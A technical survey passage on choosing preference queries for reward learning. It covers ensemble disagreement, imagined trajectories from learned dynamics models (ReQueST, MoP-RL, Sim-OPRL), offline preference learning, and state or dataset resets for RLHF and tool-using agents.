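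DUO's results also show that the timing of questions matters. DUO often uses fewer questions per session than its limit allows, so its budget lasts longer into training. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similar period for the four-legged walker, those methods all improved, though DUO still did better. A designer could try spreading questions out before adopting a more complicated selection rule.

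A newer method, *UBP2* (2026), favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The agent plans its behaviour similarly, combining expected return with its uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value of future states. UBP2 succeeded earlier than the competing methods in most tasks, but it depends on a learned dynamics model as well as on the choice of queries.

These comparisons have several weaknesses. Each group found that its own method worked best, and neither the SENIOR nor the DUO experiments included the other method. Most of the answers came from simulated raters that knew the true reward. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, their selection rule performed much worse. Feng and colleagues tested five kinds of imperfect simulated rater, and DUO usually stayed ahead, although QPA did slightly better when the rater made random mistakes.

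There is little evidence from real people. In DUO's user study, one person who already knew the task gave each method 150 answers to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials with DUO and could hardly stand up with PEBBLE. SENIOR's policies learned in simulation and were then tested on a physical arm. They succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials on four tasks, compared with 35% to 100% for the best other method on each task. The policies transferred well, but these tests don't show that SENIOR could learn from a physical robot's own experience.

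### Warning signs

Near-identical pairs are a particular risk when both segments come from the same run. Two 50-step segments that start one step apart share 49 steps. The learner can exclude overlapping segments and require a minimum amount of movement. As with synthesized queries, many "about equal" answers suggest such pairs.

DUO's grouping keeps near-copies out of a batch, but it uses the reward model's predictions to judge which questions are alike. If the model predicts the same differences in reward for a pair about the rug and a pair about the desk, the learner might put them in the same group and drop one, even though the answers would teach it about different weights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overlook some features of the trajectories. Someone should check a few of the discarded pairs to see whether they really repeat the chosen ones.

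The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. They all learn from the same answers and usually share a design, so they can make the same mistake in situations that the answers do not cover. Measuring disagreement cannot reveal a shared mistake, and a filter that removes unanimous pairs also removes the queries that could expose it. In the last row of the first table, for example, all three networks could be wrong about the rug and the variance would still be 0.

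A simple way to check the networks for overconfidence is to ask the person about a random sample of pairs on which they confidently agree. If the networks predict the answers with 88% confidence, the person should agree with them in about 26 of 30 cases. Agreement in only 18 would be very unlikely by chance and would show that the networks are overconfident. The sample should include some unusual behaviour, since the networks are most likely to be right about what the agent does often.

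Errors can also persist when the reward model underrates a place, because the agent stays away and no new clips of it appear. If the model overrates a place, the agent tends to go there, so people see clips of it and their answers can correct the mistake. Suppose the corridor's owner wants the rug vacuumed. When asked about the two-step rug pair, the owner still has a 12% chance of picking the wrong segment. If the robot trains on that wrong answer and learns to avoid the rug, and queries come only from recent behaviour, the owner may never get another query about the rug.

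Exploration bonuses reduce this risk by making uncertain places more attractive to the agent, but they shrink over time, and RUNE's bonus disappears wherever the networks agree. A designer can also list places the agent visited early in training and has since abandoned, then ask a few questions about old recordings made there. Hu and colleagues found that drawing 20% of queries from the whole buffer slowed learning, but a few questions about abandoned places would take up a much smaller share of the queries.

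## Building queries with a learned model of the environment

All the queries in the previous section show something the agent has done. A learned dynamics model also allows queries about behaviour that nobody has tried, though the model may predict that behaviour wrongly.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record. The agent, or a person controlling it, moves around the environment while the learner stores every transition. Nobody answers any questions yet.
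2. Fit. The learner trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Imagine. The learner picks a start state and a sequence of actions. The model predicts one step at a time, with each prediction serving as the starting point for the next.
4. Ask. The learner scores pairs of imagined segments, and a person compares the best ones.
5. Train. The learner fits a reward function to the answers and looks for a policy that does well inside the model.
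6. Check. The agent runs that policy in the real environment, and the designer compares the outcome with the prediction.

Suppose the corridor robot has tried to move right 200 times on the bare floor and succeeded 180 times. A simple model would predict a 90% success rate in every cell. The learner can then use the model to generate the rug pair from cell 6, even if the robot has never passed cell 3. But if the rug makes the wheels slip half the time, the real robot needs two attempts on average to drive off it, while the model predicts 1.1. The owner would see a clip in which the robot spends little more than half as long on the rug as it really would.

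### Searching for useful hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. It learns one model of the states in which episodes start and another of what happens after each action. Together, these models give every possible trajectory a likelihood p, which is high if the trajectory resembles the recordings. An optimizer then searches for the trajectory with the highest

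J + λ × log p

J measures how useful feedback on the trajectory would be, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. The learner uses four versions of J and synthesizes a separate trajectory for each:

- Uncertainty: an ensemble of reward networks disagrees about the trajectory.
- High predicted reward: the trajectory shows what the reward model currently rates as best, so that the person can catch errors before an agent exploits them.
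- Low predicted reward: the trajectory adds examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
- Novelty: the trajectory is far from everything the person has already labelled.

In ReQueST, a person labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing trajectories, and each category has a fixed reward. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons could work in principle. For example, a learner could pair the trajectory with the highest predicted reward with a recorded one that the person likes. If the person prefers the recorded one, the reward model has probably overrated the other. Because ReQueST gets a label for every step, its label counts don't show how many comparisons a learner would need.

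The main test was transfer to new start states. In a 2D navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines took their queries only from behaviour in the training environment, produced by random actions or a policy that maximized the current reward estimate. They learned nothing about the trap, never completed the task from the new start, and had a failure rate of 75%.

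However, the researchers wrote the movement rule for this test themselves instead of using a learned dynamics model. They also set λ to 0, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. The result shows the value of being able to ask about any state, which is an advantage of a full simulator. An experiment with a car-racing game did use a dynamics model learned from images, but its start states were the same in training and testing, so neither experiment tested a learned model and new start states together. ReQueST still drove better than the baselines in the racing game, mostly because the baselines' clips lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

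ReQueST's advantage also depended on a shift between training and test conditions. It did no better than the baselines when Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation agent from its original start, or when they left the digits unchanged in a digit-recognition task. Queries drawn from the agent's real behaviour work well for situations it will keep meeting.

Showing people the behavior that the reward model rated highly helped correct cases where it predicted too much reward. Early in the navigation task, the model had been trained on neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so it predicted that going past the goal into the corner would be even better. The queries with the highest predicted reward then showed that corner, and the simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

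### A test with people in a 3D environment

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

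Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, having been told to avoid the dangers. Their 15,000 trajectories provided about 10 million frames for training the dynamics model. Contractors then spent 10 hours judging imagined 50-step clips, each covering less than a second of play. They drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, which gave more detailed feedback than comparisons.

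The first 500 clips came from random actions inside the model. For the next 200, an optimizer adjusted the actions to maximize predicted reward in 100 clips and minimize it in the other 100. The optimizer did not use the other two ReQueST objectives, uncertainty and novelty.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Across the cliff-edge environments, training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard agent by trial and error. The contractors' mistakes while exploring limited the improvement more than the trained agent's mistakes did. Even when Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with an unsafe event and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe. A learner can therefore learn that people dislike the edge without a recording of anyone falling off it, perhaps because the contractors drew low rewards for clips that came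 close to the edge.

This is good evidence that people can judge imagined clips, but it doesn't show that imagined clips are better than real ones. The standard agent received the true reward and learned from its own falls, so the comparison measures the safety of the whole method. The ReQueST agent also needed a hand-written bonus for eating apples, because the contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple and the agent would have learned to stand next to one.

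Exploration took 94% of the human time, but a designer could reuse the dynamics model for several tasks in the same environment, since the model does not depend on what people want.

### Taking pairs from a planner

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, ask for comparisons and get their candidate segments as a by-product of planning. Their method is called MoP-RL. At every step, its planner works as follows:

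1. Draw many action sequences at random and use the model to predict where each would lead from the agent's current state.
2. Keep the sequences with the highest predicted reward.
3. Draw new sequences similar to those, and repeat.
4. After the last round, carry out the first action of the resulting plan in the real environment, then plan again from the new state.

The early rounds contain varied behaviour, while the last contains many versions of what the reward model currently rates as best, so pairs from the last round alone could be too similar to compare. MoP-RL therefore keeps some trajectories from every round and chooses pairs by information gain. In the corridor, an early plan might leave the robot in cell 6 while a late one drives it onto the rug, which gives the learner the rug pair.

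The learner saves these trajectories at one random moment in each episode, so they all start from the agent's state at that moment. This produces a common-start query without a reset. The start state is also certain to be valid, which avoids one of the problems with synthesizing a start state.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which can only build queries from real behaviour. The table gives the number of rollouts, or runs in the real environment, separately for initial exploration and the training that followed. Both methods received the same number of answers in each task.

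| Task and number of answers | Method | Exploration rollouts | Training rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with known coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze seen as images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm that scratches an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Average reward −46.1 |
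| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Average reward −26.9 |

MoP-RL clearly saved rollouts once training had begun. But in the first maze, it used 1,030 rollouts in total, while PEBBLE used 350. There, the model saves rollouts overall only if the designer reuses it. If both methods could reuse their exploration for each new user, and the other numbers stayed the same, each method would need 1,150 rollouts in total for five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer than PEBBLE beyond that. In the image maze, MoP-RL used fewer rollouts in total, but Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images for this test.

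The queries account for only part of the savings, because MoP-RL also uses the model to choose its actions, while PEBBLE has to learn a policy by trial and error. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that kept the planner but asked the rater about real segments. The simulated rater skipped pairs that were too close and never made mistakes, so the results don't show how well people would judge imagined pairs.

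A learned model can also generate comparisons without asking a person to judge them. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a few imperfect demonstrations, then ran it inside the model with different amounts of random noise. They assumed that less noise meant better behaviour, so they ranked the less noisy runs higher. With two demonstrations, success in the first maze reached 100% after 18 training rollouts, compared with 0% without demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, success in the image maze rose from 25% to 69%. The assumption is risky when a demonstration contains a habit the user dislikes, because the least noisy runs will copy that habit most closely.

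The image experiments by Rahtz and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used video predictors from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what newer predictors could do. More realistic video would be easier to judge, but it could also make a wrong prediction harder to notice.

### Drawing pairs from a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes the agent cannot collect more data, as in a hospital, where trying unusual treatments to see what happens would be unacceptable. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents a method for this setting called OPRL. It samples pairs of segments from existing recordings and asks people to compare the most informative pairs. It then fits a reward to their answers, uses that reward to score every recorded transition, and trains a policy from the recordings alone. OPRL needs no dynamics model,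 and people see only events that really happened.

Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks beat random selection in four of the five main tasks. In a simple maze, policies scored 94 with disagreement and 78 with random selection, where 100 is the score with the true reward. In a traffic-merging task, random selection scored higher, 110 to 89. Each result is an average of only three runs. In a pilot study with six people, a policy for a larger maze scored 123, compared with 135 for the true reward.

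An agent can learn a task from recordings that never show it in full. In one experiment, an agent learned to circle an open room from a dataset that contained only trips between random points in it. In another dataset, a cart moved at random and kept its pole balanced for an average of 23 steps out of 200. After training, the average rose to 111. The reward function scores each state separately, so the learner can combine pieces of different recordings into behaviour that appears in none of them.

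Shin and colleagues also found that policies can score well on many of the standard tests without an informative reward. They replaced every reward in the recordings with the same constant and trained policies as usual. For a one-legged robot recorded at medium skill, the policy scored 1,193, slightly more than the 1,152 scored with the true reward. The training algorithms often end up copying the recorded behaviour, so they do well whenever that behaviour is good. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that the learner learned anything from the answers. A designer should try a constant reward first and use the test only if performance is clearly worse than with the true reward.

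### Asking about imagined behaviour instead

Suppose every recorded trip along the corridor crosses the rug. The owner can compare any number of these trips without revealing much about the rug, because the rug's reward cancels out. A learned model could generate a trip that stops just before the rug, for the owner to compare with a recorded one.

Sim-OPRL, the method Pace and colleagues propose, works from the same kind of recordings as OPRL but shows people imagined trajectories. It first fits five transition networks to the recordings. For each question, it then takes these steps:

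1. Train one policy for each reward network inside the learned model, with a penalty for going where the transition networks disagree.
2. Run each policy in the model several times.
3. Among trajectories from different policies, find the pair whose comparison the reward networks disagree about most.
4. Ask a person about that pair and refit the reward networks.

The rule is pessimistic about transitions but optimistic about rewards, in that it favors queries that expose disagreement about rewards. Each candidate policy is optimal under some plausible reward, so the answers help choose between policies the agent might use.

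### What the two bounds say

Pace and colleagues bound the gap in expected reward between the best possible policy and the one each method learns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds are:

Recorded pairs: gap ≤ H × R_max × C_T × √(c_T × L_T / N_o) + 2 × α × κ × C_R × √(c_R × L_R / N_p)

Imagined pairs: gap ≤ H × R_max × C_T × √(c_T × L_T / N_o) + 2 × κ × √(c_R × L_R / N_p)

The part before the plus sign is the transition term, which covers errors in the dynamics model. The part after it is the reward term, which covers errors in the learned reward. The symbols have these meanings:

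- N_o is the number of recorded transitions, and N_p is the number of answers.
- H is the number of steps in an episode, and R_max is the highest reward a trajectory can have.
- C_T is the transition coverage factor. It compares the model's possible error along the best policy's path with its typical error on the recordings, and takes the worst case.
- C_R is the reward coverage factor. It divides the learner's uncertainty about comparisons that involve the best policy by its uncertainty about an average recorded pair.
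- α is 1 if the learner picks recorded pairs at random and at most 1 if it picks them by uncertainty.
- κ is large when some answers are almost certain. If two trajectories can differ by 2 points, it is 9.5, and at 4 points it is 57, because near-certain answers say little about the size of a difference.
- L_T and L_R are logarithms that grow with the variety of transition and reward functions the learner considers, and as δ shrinks. c_T and c_R are constants.

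Only C_R disappears when the learner imagines its pairs, along with α, which applies only to choosing from recordings. C_T stays exactly the same.

C_R disappears because of how Sim-OPRL chooses its queries. With high probability, its candidate policies include the best policy that the recordings can support. The learner asks about the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so its uncertainty about that policy can't be greater than its uncertainty about the pairs it shows. Using recorded pairs doesn't guarantee this, because the recordings may contain little that resembles a good policy.

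C_T remains because generating more trajectories from the learned model adds no information about how the environment works. Suppose the best corridor policy spends 10% of its steps on the rug, but only 0.1% of the recorded steps were there. C_T could then be as high as 100, and collecting more answers to queries would not reduce it.

The number of answers needed to reach a given reward term grows with the square of C_R. If α is 1 and C_R is 3, the bound for recorded pairs requires about nine times as many answers as the bound for imagined pairs. These are worst-case bounds, so the real saving may be much smaller. If the learner already knows more about the best policy than about typical recordings, α × C_R could fall below 1, and the bound for recorded pairs would then be lower.

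A poor model also increases the number of answers needed. If the transition term is ε_T and the designer will accept a gap of ε, that number is proportional to 1 / (ε − ε_T)². With a target of 20 points, a transition error of 15 requires nine times as many answers as an error of 5. As the error approaches 20, the number grows without limit, though in practice errors in the two models sometimes cancel out.

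The proofs assume that the true transition and reward functions are among those the learner considers, and that the learner's uncertainty estimates are reliable. They also assume that people judge an imagined trajectory as they would a real one.

### How many answers the imagined pairs saved

The table adds random selection, Sim-OPRL and a star-shaped test problem to the earlier counts of answers needed to come within 20 points of the best policy:

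| Environment | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, by uncertainty | Imagined pairs (Sim-OPRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Running robot, random recordings | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | Target not reached | 642 | 225 |

The star-shaped problem was built to make recorded pairs uninformative. All 40 recordings passed through the same bad state, so the learner found out about that state only slowly by comparing them, as in the rug example above. Sim-OPRL could generate a route that avoided the state with its learned model. Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer answers than uncertainty-based selection in the grid world, the maze and the running-robot task, and 65% fewer in the sepsis treatment task.

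Besides imagining the pairs, Sim-OPRL asked about policies that might be best. Lindner and colleagues showed with IDRL that this can help even when all the behaviour is real. In these experiments, OPRL picked each question from just 45 candidate pairs, so a larger search might have narrowed the gap.

Sim-OPRL's advantage was less clear when the number of answers was fixed. On the running robot, with 30 answers per method and only random recordings, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and uncertainty-based OPRL scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error. With much better recordings, they scored 80 and 72. All the answers came from the true reward function, so these experiments do not measure how people respond to flawed predictions.

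Pace and colleagues suggest that a hospital might prefer to show experts synthetic patient records, because access to real ones is carefully controlled.

### Questions about places the model does not know

Reward networks disagree most about states covered by few answers. If the agent has also seldom visited those states, the dynamics model has little data on them. Searching for informative queries then leads the learner to the states where the dynamics model's predictions are least reliable. A hand-written simulator has errors too, but there is no general reason for them to cluster around the queries that look most informative.

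If the learned model makes a false prediction, the person may judge behaviour that could never happen, as with any inaccurate simulator. Even if their answer is correct, the learner may train a policy that depends on the false prediction.

For example, suppose the learned model mistakenly predicts that a robot leaving cell 6 always jumps to cell 8. Imagined trips would then never touch the rug, and the owner could approve a fast run to the end of the corridor. The real robot would cross the rug on every trip, although the owner was never asked about crossing it.

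### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Sim-OPRL trains its candidate policies on

predicted reward − λ_T × u_T

Here u_T is the largest disagreement between any two transition networks, multiplied by R_max. In the star-shaped problem, Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism first from the imagined trajectories and then from the final policy, and performance fell both times.

But the penalty can rule out a query the learner needs. Suppose one transition network gives the robot a 90% chance of moving when it drives on the rug, and another gives it 40%. Their disagreement, summed over the two outcomes, is 1. If R_max is 4 and λ_T is 0.5, the penalty for each such step is 2 points. If a reward network assigns the rug +1, the total is then −1, so even the candidate policy that is supposed to favor the rug avoids it. With λ_T below 0.25, the total would be positive and the robot would drive on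 the rug.

The theory does not help much in choosing λ_T, because nobody can compute the exact value it calls for. Pace and colleagues used 0.5 in two small environments and 1 for sepsis treatment. The penalty also depends on the networks disagreeing, so it will be zero if all five make the same mistake, as networks trained on the same data can.

If the agent can still act, it may be better to give a bonus for uncertainty about transitions instead of a penalty. The online method that Pace and colleagues used for comparison did this. Its agent went to the uncertain places, recorded what happened and retrained the model, which may partly explain why the method needed so few answers in the earlier comparison. A bonus is only acceptable where exploring is safe, and the exploration uses up real steps in the environment.

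### Keeping queries close to real behaviour

ReQueST's λ controls a similar trade-off, and no single setting worked for every task. The navigation task needed λ = 0 because the learner had to ask about places it could not reach from the training start. An intermediate value was best for digits, and following the learned dynamics exactly was best for the racing game.

The racing clips needed further restrictions. When the optimizer could change the start state freely, it produced clips that people could not have understood, even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues took each start state from a recording. MoP-RL's pairs have the same safeguard because its planner always starts from the agent's current state. However, a learner that starts only from known states may need a long imagined route to reach an unknown one.

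Prediction errors accumulate over long segments. If each predicted step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a 10-step segment is completely correct 82% of the time and a 50-step segment only 36% of the time. Later predictions also build on earlier mistakes, so they may be less accurate. Rahtz and colleagues reduced this problem by training their model on predictions several steps ahead, so that it had to stay coherent over longer segments.

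Shorter segments give the model fewer steps to get wrong, but they usually provide less information. The pair with four steps on the rug gives 0.87 bits and has a five-step rug segment, while the pair with two steps on the rug gives 0.47 bits and has a three-step one. If any error made a segment worthless, the shorter pair would be better only if the model got more than about 26% of its steps wrong. The threshold is lower if wrong segments mislead the learner instead of just wasting an answer. Short segments also make the answer depend more on what the person expects to happen next.

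### Testing the model before and after asking

A designer can test the model's predictions on recordings it was not trained on. The test starts the model in a recorded state, feeds in the actions the agent took and measures how far the prediction is from the recording after 5, 10 or 50 steps. Segments should be short enough that this error is small compared with the difference the person is supposed to judge. But the test covers only places that appear in the recordings, so the average error can be low even if the model predicts badly on a rug the agent has never visited.

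When a proposed query passes through states the agent hasn't visited, the designer can check how much the transition networks disagree along it. If a high-scoring pair depends on one uncertain step, a short visit to that part of the real environment may be more useful than an answer to the query, because it would improve the dynamics model and give the learner a real segment to show.

The last test is to run the learned policy under supervision. Rahtz and colleagues' agent planned 100 steps ahead but carried out only 50 before planning again from what it observed, which limited how far it could follow a false prediction. If the real run differs from the imagined one, the designer should add the real run to the recordings, refit the model and ask again about any pair that depended on the error.

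## Restarting only from states already visited

A learner that can restart only from saved states has fewer starting points than one using a learned model, which can start anywhere. But its continuations are actually run in the environment, so they avoid the errors a learned model may make when predicting what happens next.

### Saving a state and branching from it

The learner builds a query in five steps:

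1. Save. While the agent acts, the learner stores some of the states it passes through.
2. Restore. The learner picks a saved state and loads it.
3. Branch. The agent continues from there. The learner then loads the same state again and has the agent continue differently, for instance by following another policy.
4. Ask. A person compares the two continuations, which share a start, so neither has a head start.
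5. Save again. The learner stores the new states that the continuations reached.

One saved state can supply many queries. Ten continuations from that state form 45 pairs, and the learner can score them all by information gain and ask about only the best.

Restoring also saves steps. In the corridor, the shorter rug pair takes 18 steps from the charger. If the learner saves the robot's state in cell 6, the robot makes the 6-step trip there only once, and each such pair then takes 6 more steps. Ten pairs take 66 steps instead of 180.

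The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If the learner restored the robot's position but not its battery charge, the robot would start the second segment with less charge than it had at the start of the first. A simulator also draws random numbers, for example to decide when the wheels slip. If the learner also restores the state of the random number generator, both segments use the same sequence of random numbers.

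Suppose the robot has so far explored only cells 0 to 3, and the door to the desk is closed. The table shows which start states the learner can use:

| Start state | Available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 with 17 units of charge | Yes | The robot has been there |
| Cell 6 with 14 units | Not yet | The robot can get there by continuing from cell 3 |
| Cell 6 with 20 units | No | The robot uses at least 6 units on the way |
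| Cell 8, behind the door | No | The robot cannot get there |

A full simulator could start in all four, but the last two do not affect the robot's present task.

Saved states also make the second row easier to reach. Suppose an untrained robot picks left or right at random and its wheels never slip. Without restarts, it needs an average of 56 steps to get from the charger to the rug, even with unlimited charge. If the learner restores the farthest saved state after every wrong move, the robot needs an average of 14 steps. It also passes through cell 6 with 14 units of charge, the state where the rug pair starts.

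That rule works because the corridor has only one direction to explore. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* describes a circular problem in larger environments, where the learner has to explore to find out which states are worth revisiting but needs that information to explore efficiently. Good rules of thumb can still help. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier states and explores from them, beat the best agents trained without resets by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. However, Go-Explore had access to the game's score, so it did not have to learn a reward from people.

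### Text as a state that anyone can restore

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token to the end. The current state and action therefore determine the next state, and the learner can see all of it. The learner can restore a state just by feeding the same text back into the model.

Anyone who collects preferences between two chatbot answers to the same prompt is already using a common-start query. The learner can also branch later. If a model has written most of a summary, the learner can save that text, generate two different endings and ask which is better. The shared text adds the same reward to both totals, so the preference depends only on the endings.

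In text generation, the learner could in principle start from any string of tokens, including ones the model has never produced, which is as much access as a full simulator offers. But almost all random strings are nonsense, so restarting from recorded text keeps the queries relevant.

The learner still has to decide where to branch. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model, looks for tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct solution. For each one, it builds a pair that shares all the text before that token and differs only in the token. *GPO* (2025) goes back to the most critical step in a chain of reasoning and generates new continuations from it. It can turn these into pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferences without fitting a separate reward function.

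The Phi-4 method ranks tokens by their estimated chance of success. A person could seldom tell which of two single tokens is better, because the difference shows only in what follows. If a person is to answer the query, the learner should make both continuations long enough to show the difference.

### Dataset resets

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DR-PO, which restarts the model from restored text while training it on a learned reward. DR-PO does not choose any queries, because people have already made all the comparisons.

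DR-PO works as follows:

1. Fit a reward function to the existing comparisons.
2. Pick a recorded text at random, and a random point in it.
3. Feed the text up to that point into the current model and let the model finish it.
4. Score the result with the learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.
5. After collecting a batch of such results, update the model and repeat from step 2.

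Ordinary training always starts from the prompt. DR-PO also trains the model to continue good partial answers that it might not currently produce by itself.

The guarantee compares the final policy with any target policy that the original model covers. With probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, it states:

gap ≤ (√C_TR + √C_SFT) × κ × √(L_R / N_p) + H × √C_ST × r_max × √(L_Q / N) + optimization error

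N_p is again the number of answers, and H, κ and L_R also have the same meanings as in Pace and colleagues' bounds. L_Q is the counterpart of L_R for value functions, N is the number of restarts in each round of training, and r_max is the highest total reward. The other symbols measure coverage:

- C_TR is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of producing a whole trajectory and the original model's probability of producing it.
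- C_ST is the same ratio for reaching a single state and taking a particular action there.
- C_SFT is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories among all policies that stay within a certain distance of the original model.

Human answers appear only in the first term, and restarting does not reduce C_TR. Chang and colleagues explain that if the recorded data contain only poor behaviour, the learned reward may fail to recognize good behaviour. The coverage factor C_TR can be large even when two models seem similar. If the target policy is 1.5 times as likely as the original model to make the right choice at each of ten points, C_TR is about 58. C_ST is equally large in this case, because the final state of a text contains the whole answer.

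Chang and colleagues describe the required number of answers as growing with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable gap. But a smaller ε also requires a weaker penalty and more rounds of training, which let the policy move further from the original model. This can increase C_SFT, so halving the gap may take more than four times as many answers.

The method can also work without resets. Chang and colleagues suggest running the original model up to some point and then switching to the current policy, which takes extra steps. This works for training because the starting states only need to be typical of those the original model reaches. But a common-start query needs the same state twice, and in a random environment a second run may not reach it.

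### How well dataset resets worked

In the main experiment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned to summarize forum posts. DR-PO used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for its updates, so plain PPO is the natural comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's summary to one written by a person. The second column gives the results on news articles, which DPO, PPO and DR-PO had not trained on:

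| Method | Forum posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | 10.5% (trained on news) |
| DPO | 52.6% | 6.0% |
| PPO | 62.3% | 8.5% |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 12.0% |

The forum results are averages of three runs with 600 test summaries. DR-PO stayed almost as close to the original model as PPO did. It also beat the other methods on a dialogue task at all three model sizes tested.

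Chang and colleagues then varied the share of training episodes that began from a restored text. The win rate was 60.7% with none, 61.7% with a quarter, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all. Each figure comes from one training run, and sampling error alone is about 2 points, so the order of the middle values means little.

In the summarization experiment, DR-PO restarted from parts of human-written summaries, whereas the theory assumes restarts from the original model's text. DR-PO therefore trained from good human openings that plain PPO never started from. Some of the 8-point advantage may come from those openings, and restarting from the model's own text would show how much.

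### Agents that act through tools

Restoring the text is not enough when a language model can run commands, edit files or use websites. Suppose a coding agent installs a package at step 8, and the learner goes back to step 5 by restoring only the conversation. The package is still on the machine. A second continuation that omits the installation will work anyway, and the person will compare two segments that started in different states.

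How much the learner can restore depends on what the agent has changed:

| What has changed | How to go back | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | Feed the earlier text back in | Nothing |
| Files in the working folder | Restore a copy of the folder | Packages and databases elsewhere |
| Anything on the disk | Restore the whole disk | Programs that were running |
| A live website | Reset it if possible, then repeat the actions | Prices, other users' posts, orders already placed |
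| What a user has seen | No reliable way | The user remembers it |

Several recent systems restore sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. *AgentRewind* (2026) records the agent's working folder after each step and can restore deleted or edited files, but only those it tracks. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a full restore can also preserve progress stored in a database, an installed package or a running service. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return to an earlier point within milliseconds or start many copies from the middle of a run. It saves each state while the agent waits for the language model to respond, so saving adds little delay. *Planarian* (2026) offers similar operations for local and remote state together.

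Websites are harder to return to an earlier state. *WebOperator* (2025) repeats the agent's earlier actions in a separate browser tab and switches to the restored page only if every page along the way matches its saved copy. This method detects a failed restoration but cannot undo a purchase or a sent message.

In conversations, a learner can replace the user with a model. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) has a language model with 70 billion parameters write the user's next question. The learner can then restart the conversation at any point, but it again relies on a learned dynamics model, and a real user might have replied differently.

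### Preference pairs from the middle of a task

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, build preference pairs by branching from failed attempts at research tasks. Their method, CSO, has five steps:

1. Collect attempts in which the agent failed.
2. At each step of an attempt, ask a stronger model for five alternative actions.
3. Have a language model score all the actions from 0 to 1. Keep the steps where the agent's own action scored low and an alternative scored above 0.65.
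4. Go back to each of those steps, take the alternative action and let the original agent finish the task.
5. If it now succeeds, record a preference for the alternative over the original action, and train on these pairs with DPO.

Li and colleagues extended the agent's software so that it could continue from any intermediate state, which the fourth step requires. They define a state as the task plus the history of actions and observations. This definition leaves out the condition of the website itself, so the website may have changed between the original attempt and the new one, and a success could be due to that change.

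The agent answered 49.5% of 103 test questions after this training, up from 35.9% before. The best competing method, which also compared individual steps, reached 44.6%, about five questions fewer. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 23 to 29.

Part of the improvement came from the stronger model. When the pairs used the agent's own successful actions instead of the stronger model's, accuracy was 42.7%, so about half of the gain remained. Checking each alternative by completing the task also helped. Without that check, CSO produced 4,126 pairs instead of 671, but accuracy fell to 43.6%.

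No person labelled any of these pairs, so although the results show that branching can locate important decisions, they don't show that people find the resulting queries easy to answer. A learner could use the same branches to collect human answers by showing a person both continuations. This would be most useful where the quality of the work can't be tested automatically.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about restoring, though it uses automatic test results as rewards instead of preferences. It runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine and saves the conversation and the whole disk after every turn, storing only what has changed since the last one. It forbids background programs, so it does not need to save the machine's memory.

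When an attempt fails, the same model reads the test results, chooses a saved state and writes the first action of a new attempt. On one benchmark, this raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 42.5% to 85.8%. Four attempts from scratch solved 68.1% and used more than twice as many tokens.

When SPROUT returned to the chosen state without suggesting a new action, the share was much lower, at 49.6%. This is probably because an agent restored to the same point with the same history tends to repeat itself. In a comparison query, this repetition would produce two nearly identical segments, and comparing them would give the learner almost no information. The learner may therefore need to make the branches differ by using different policies or prescribing a different first action.

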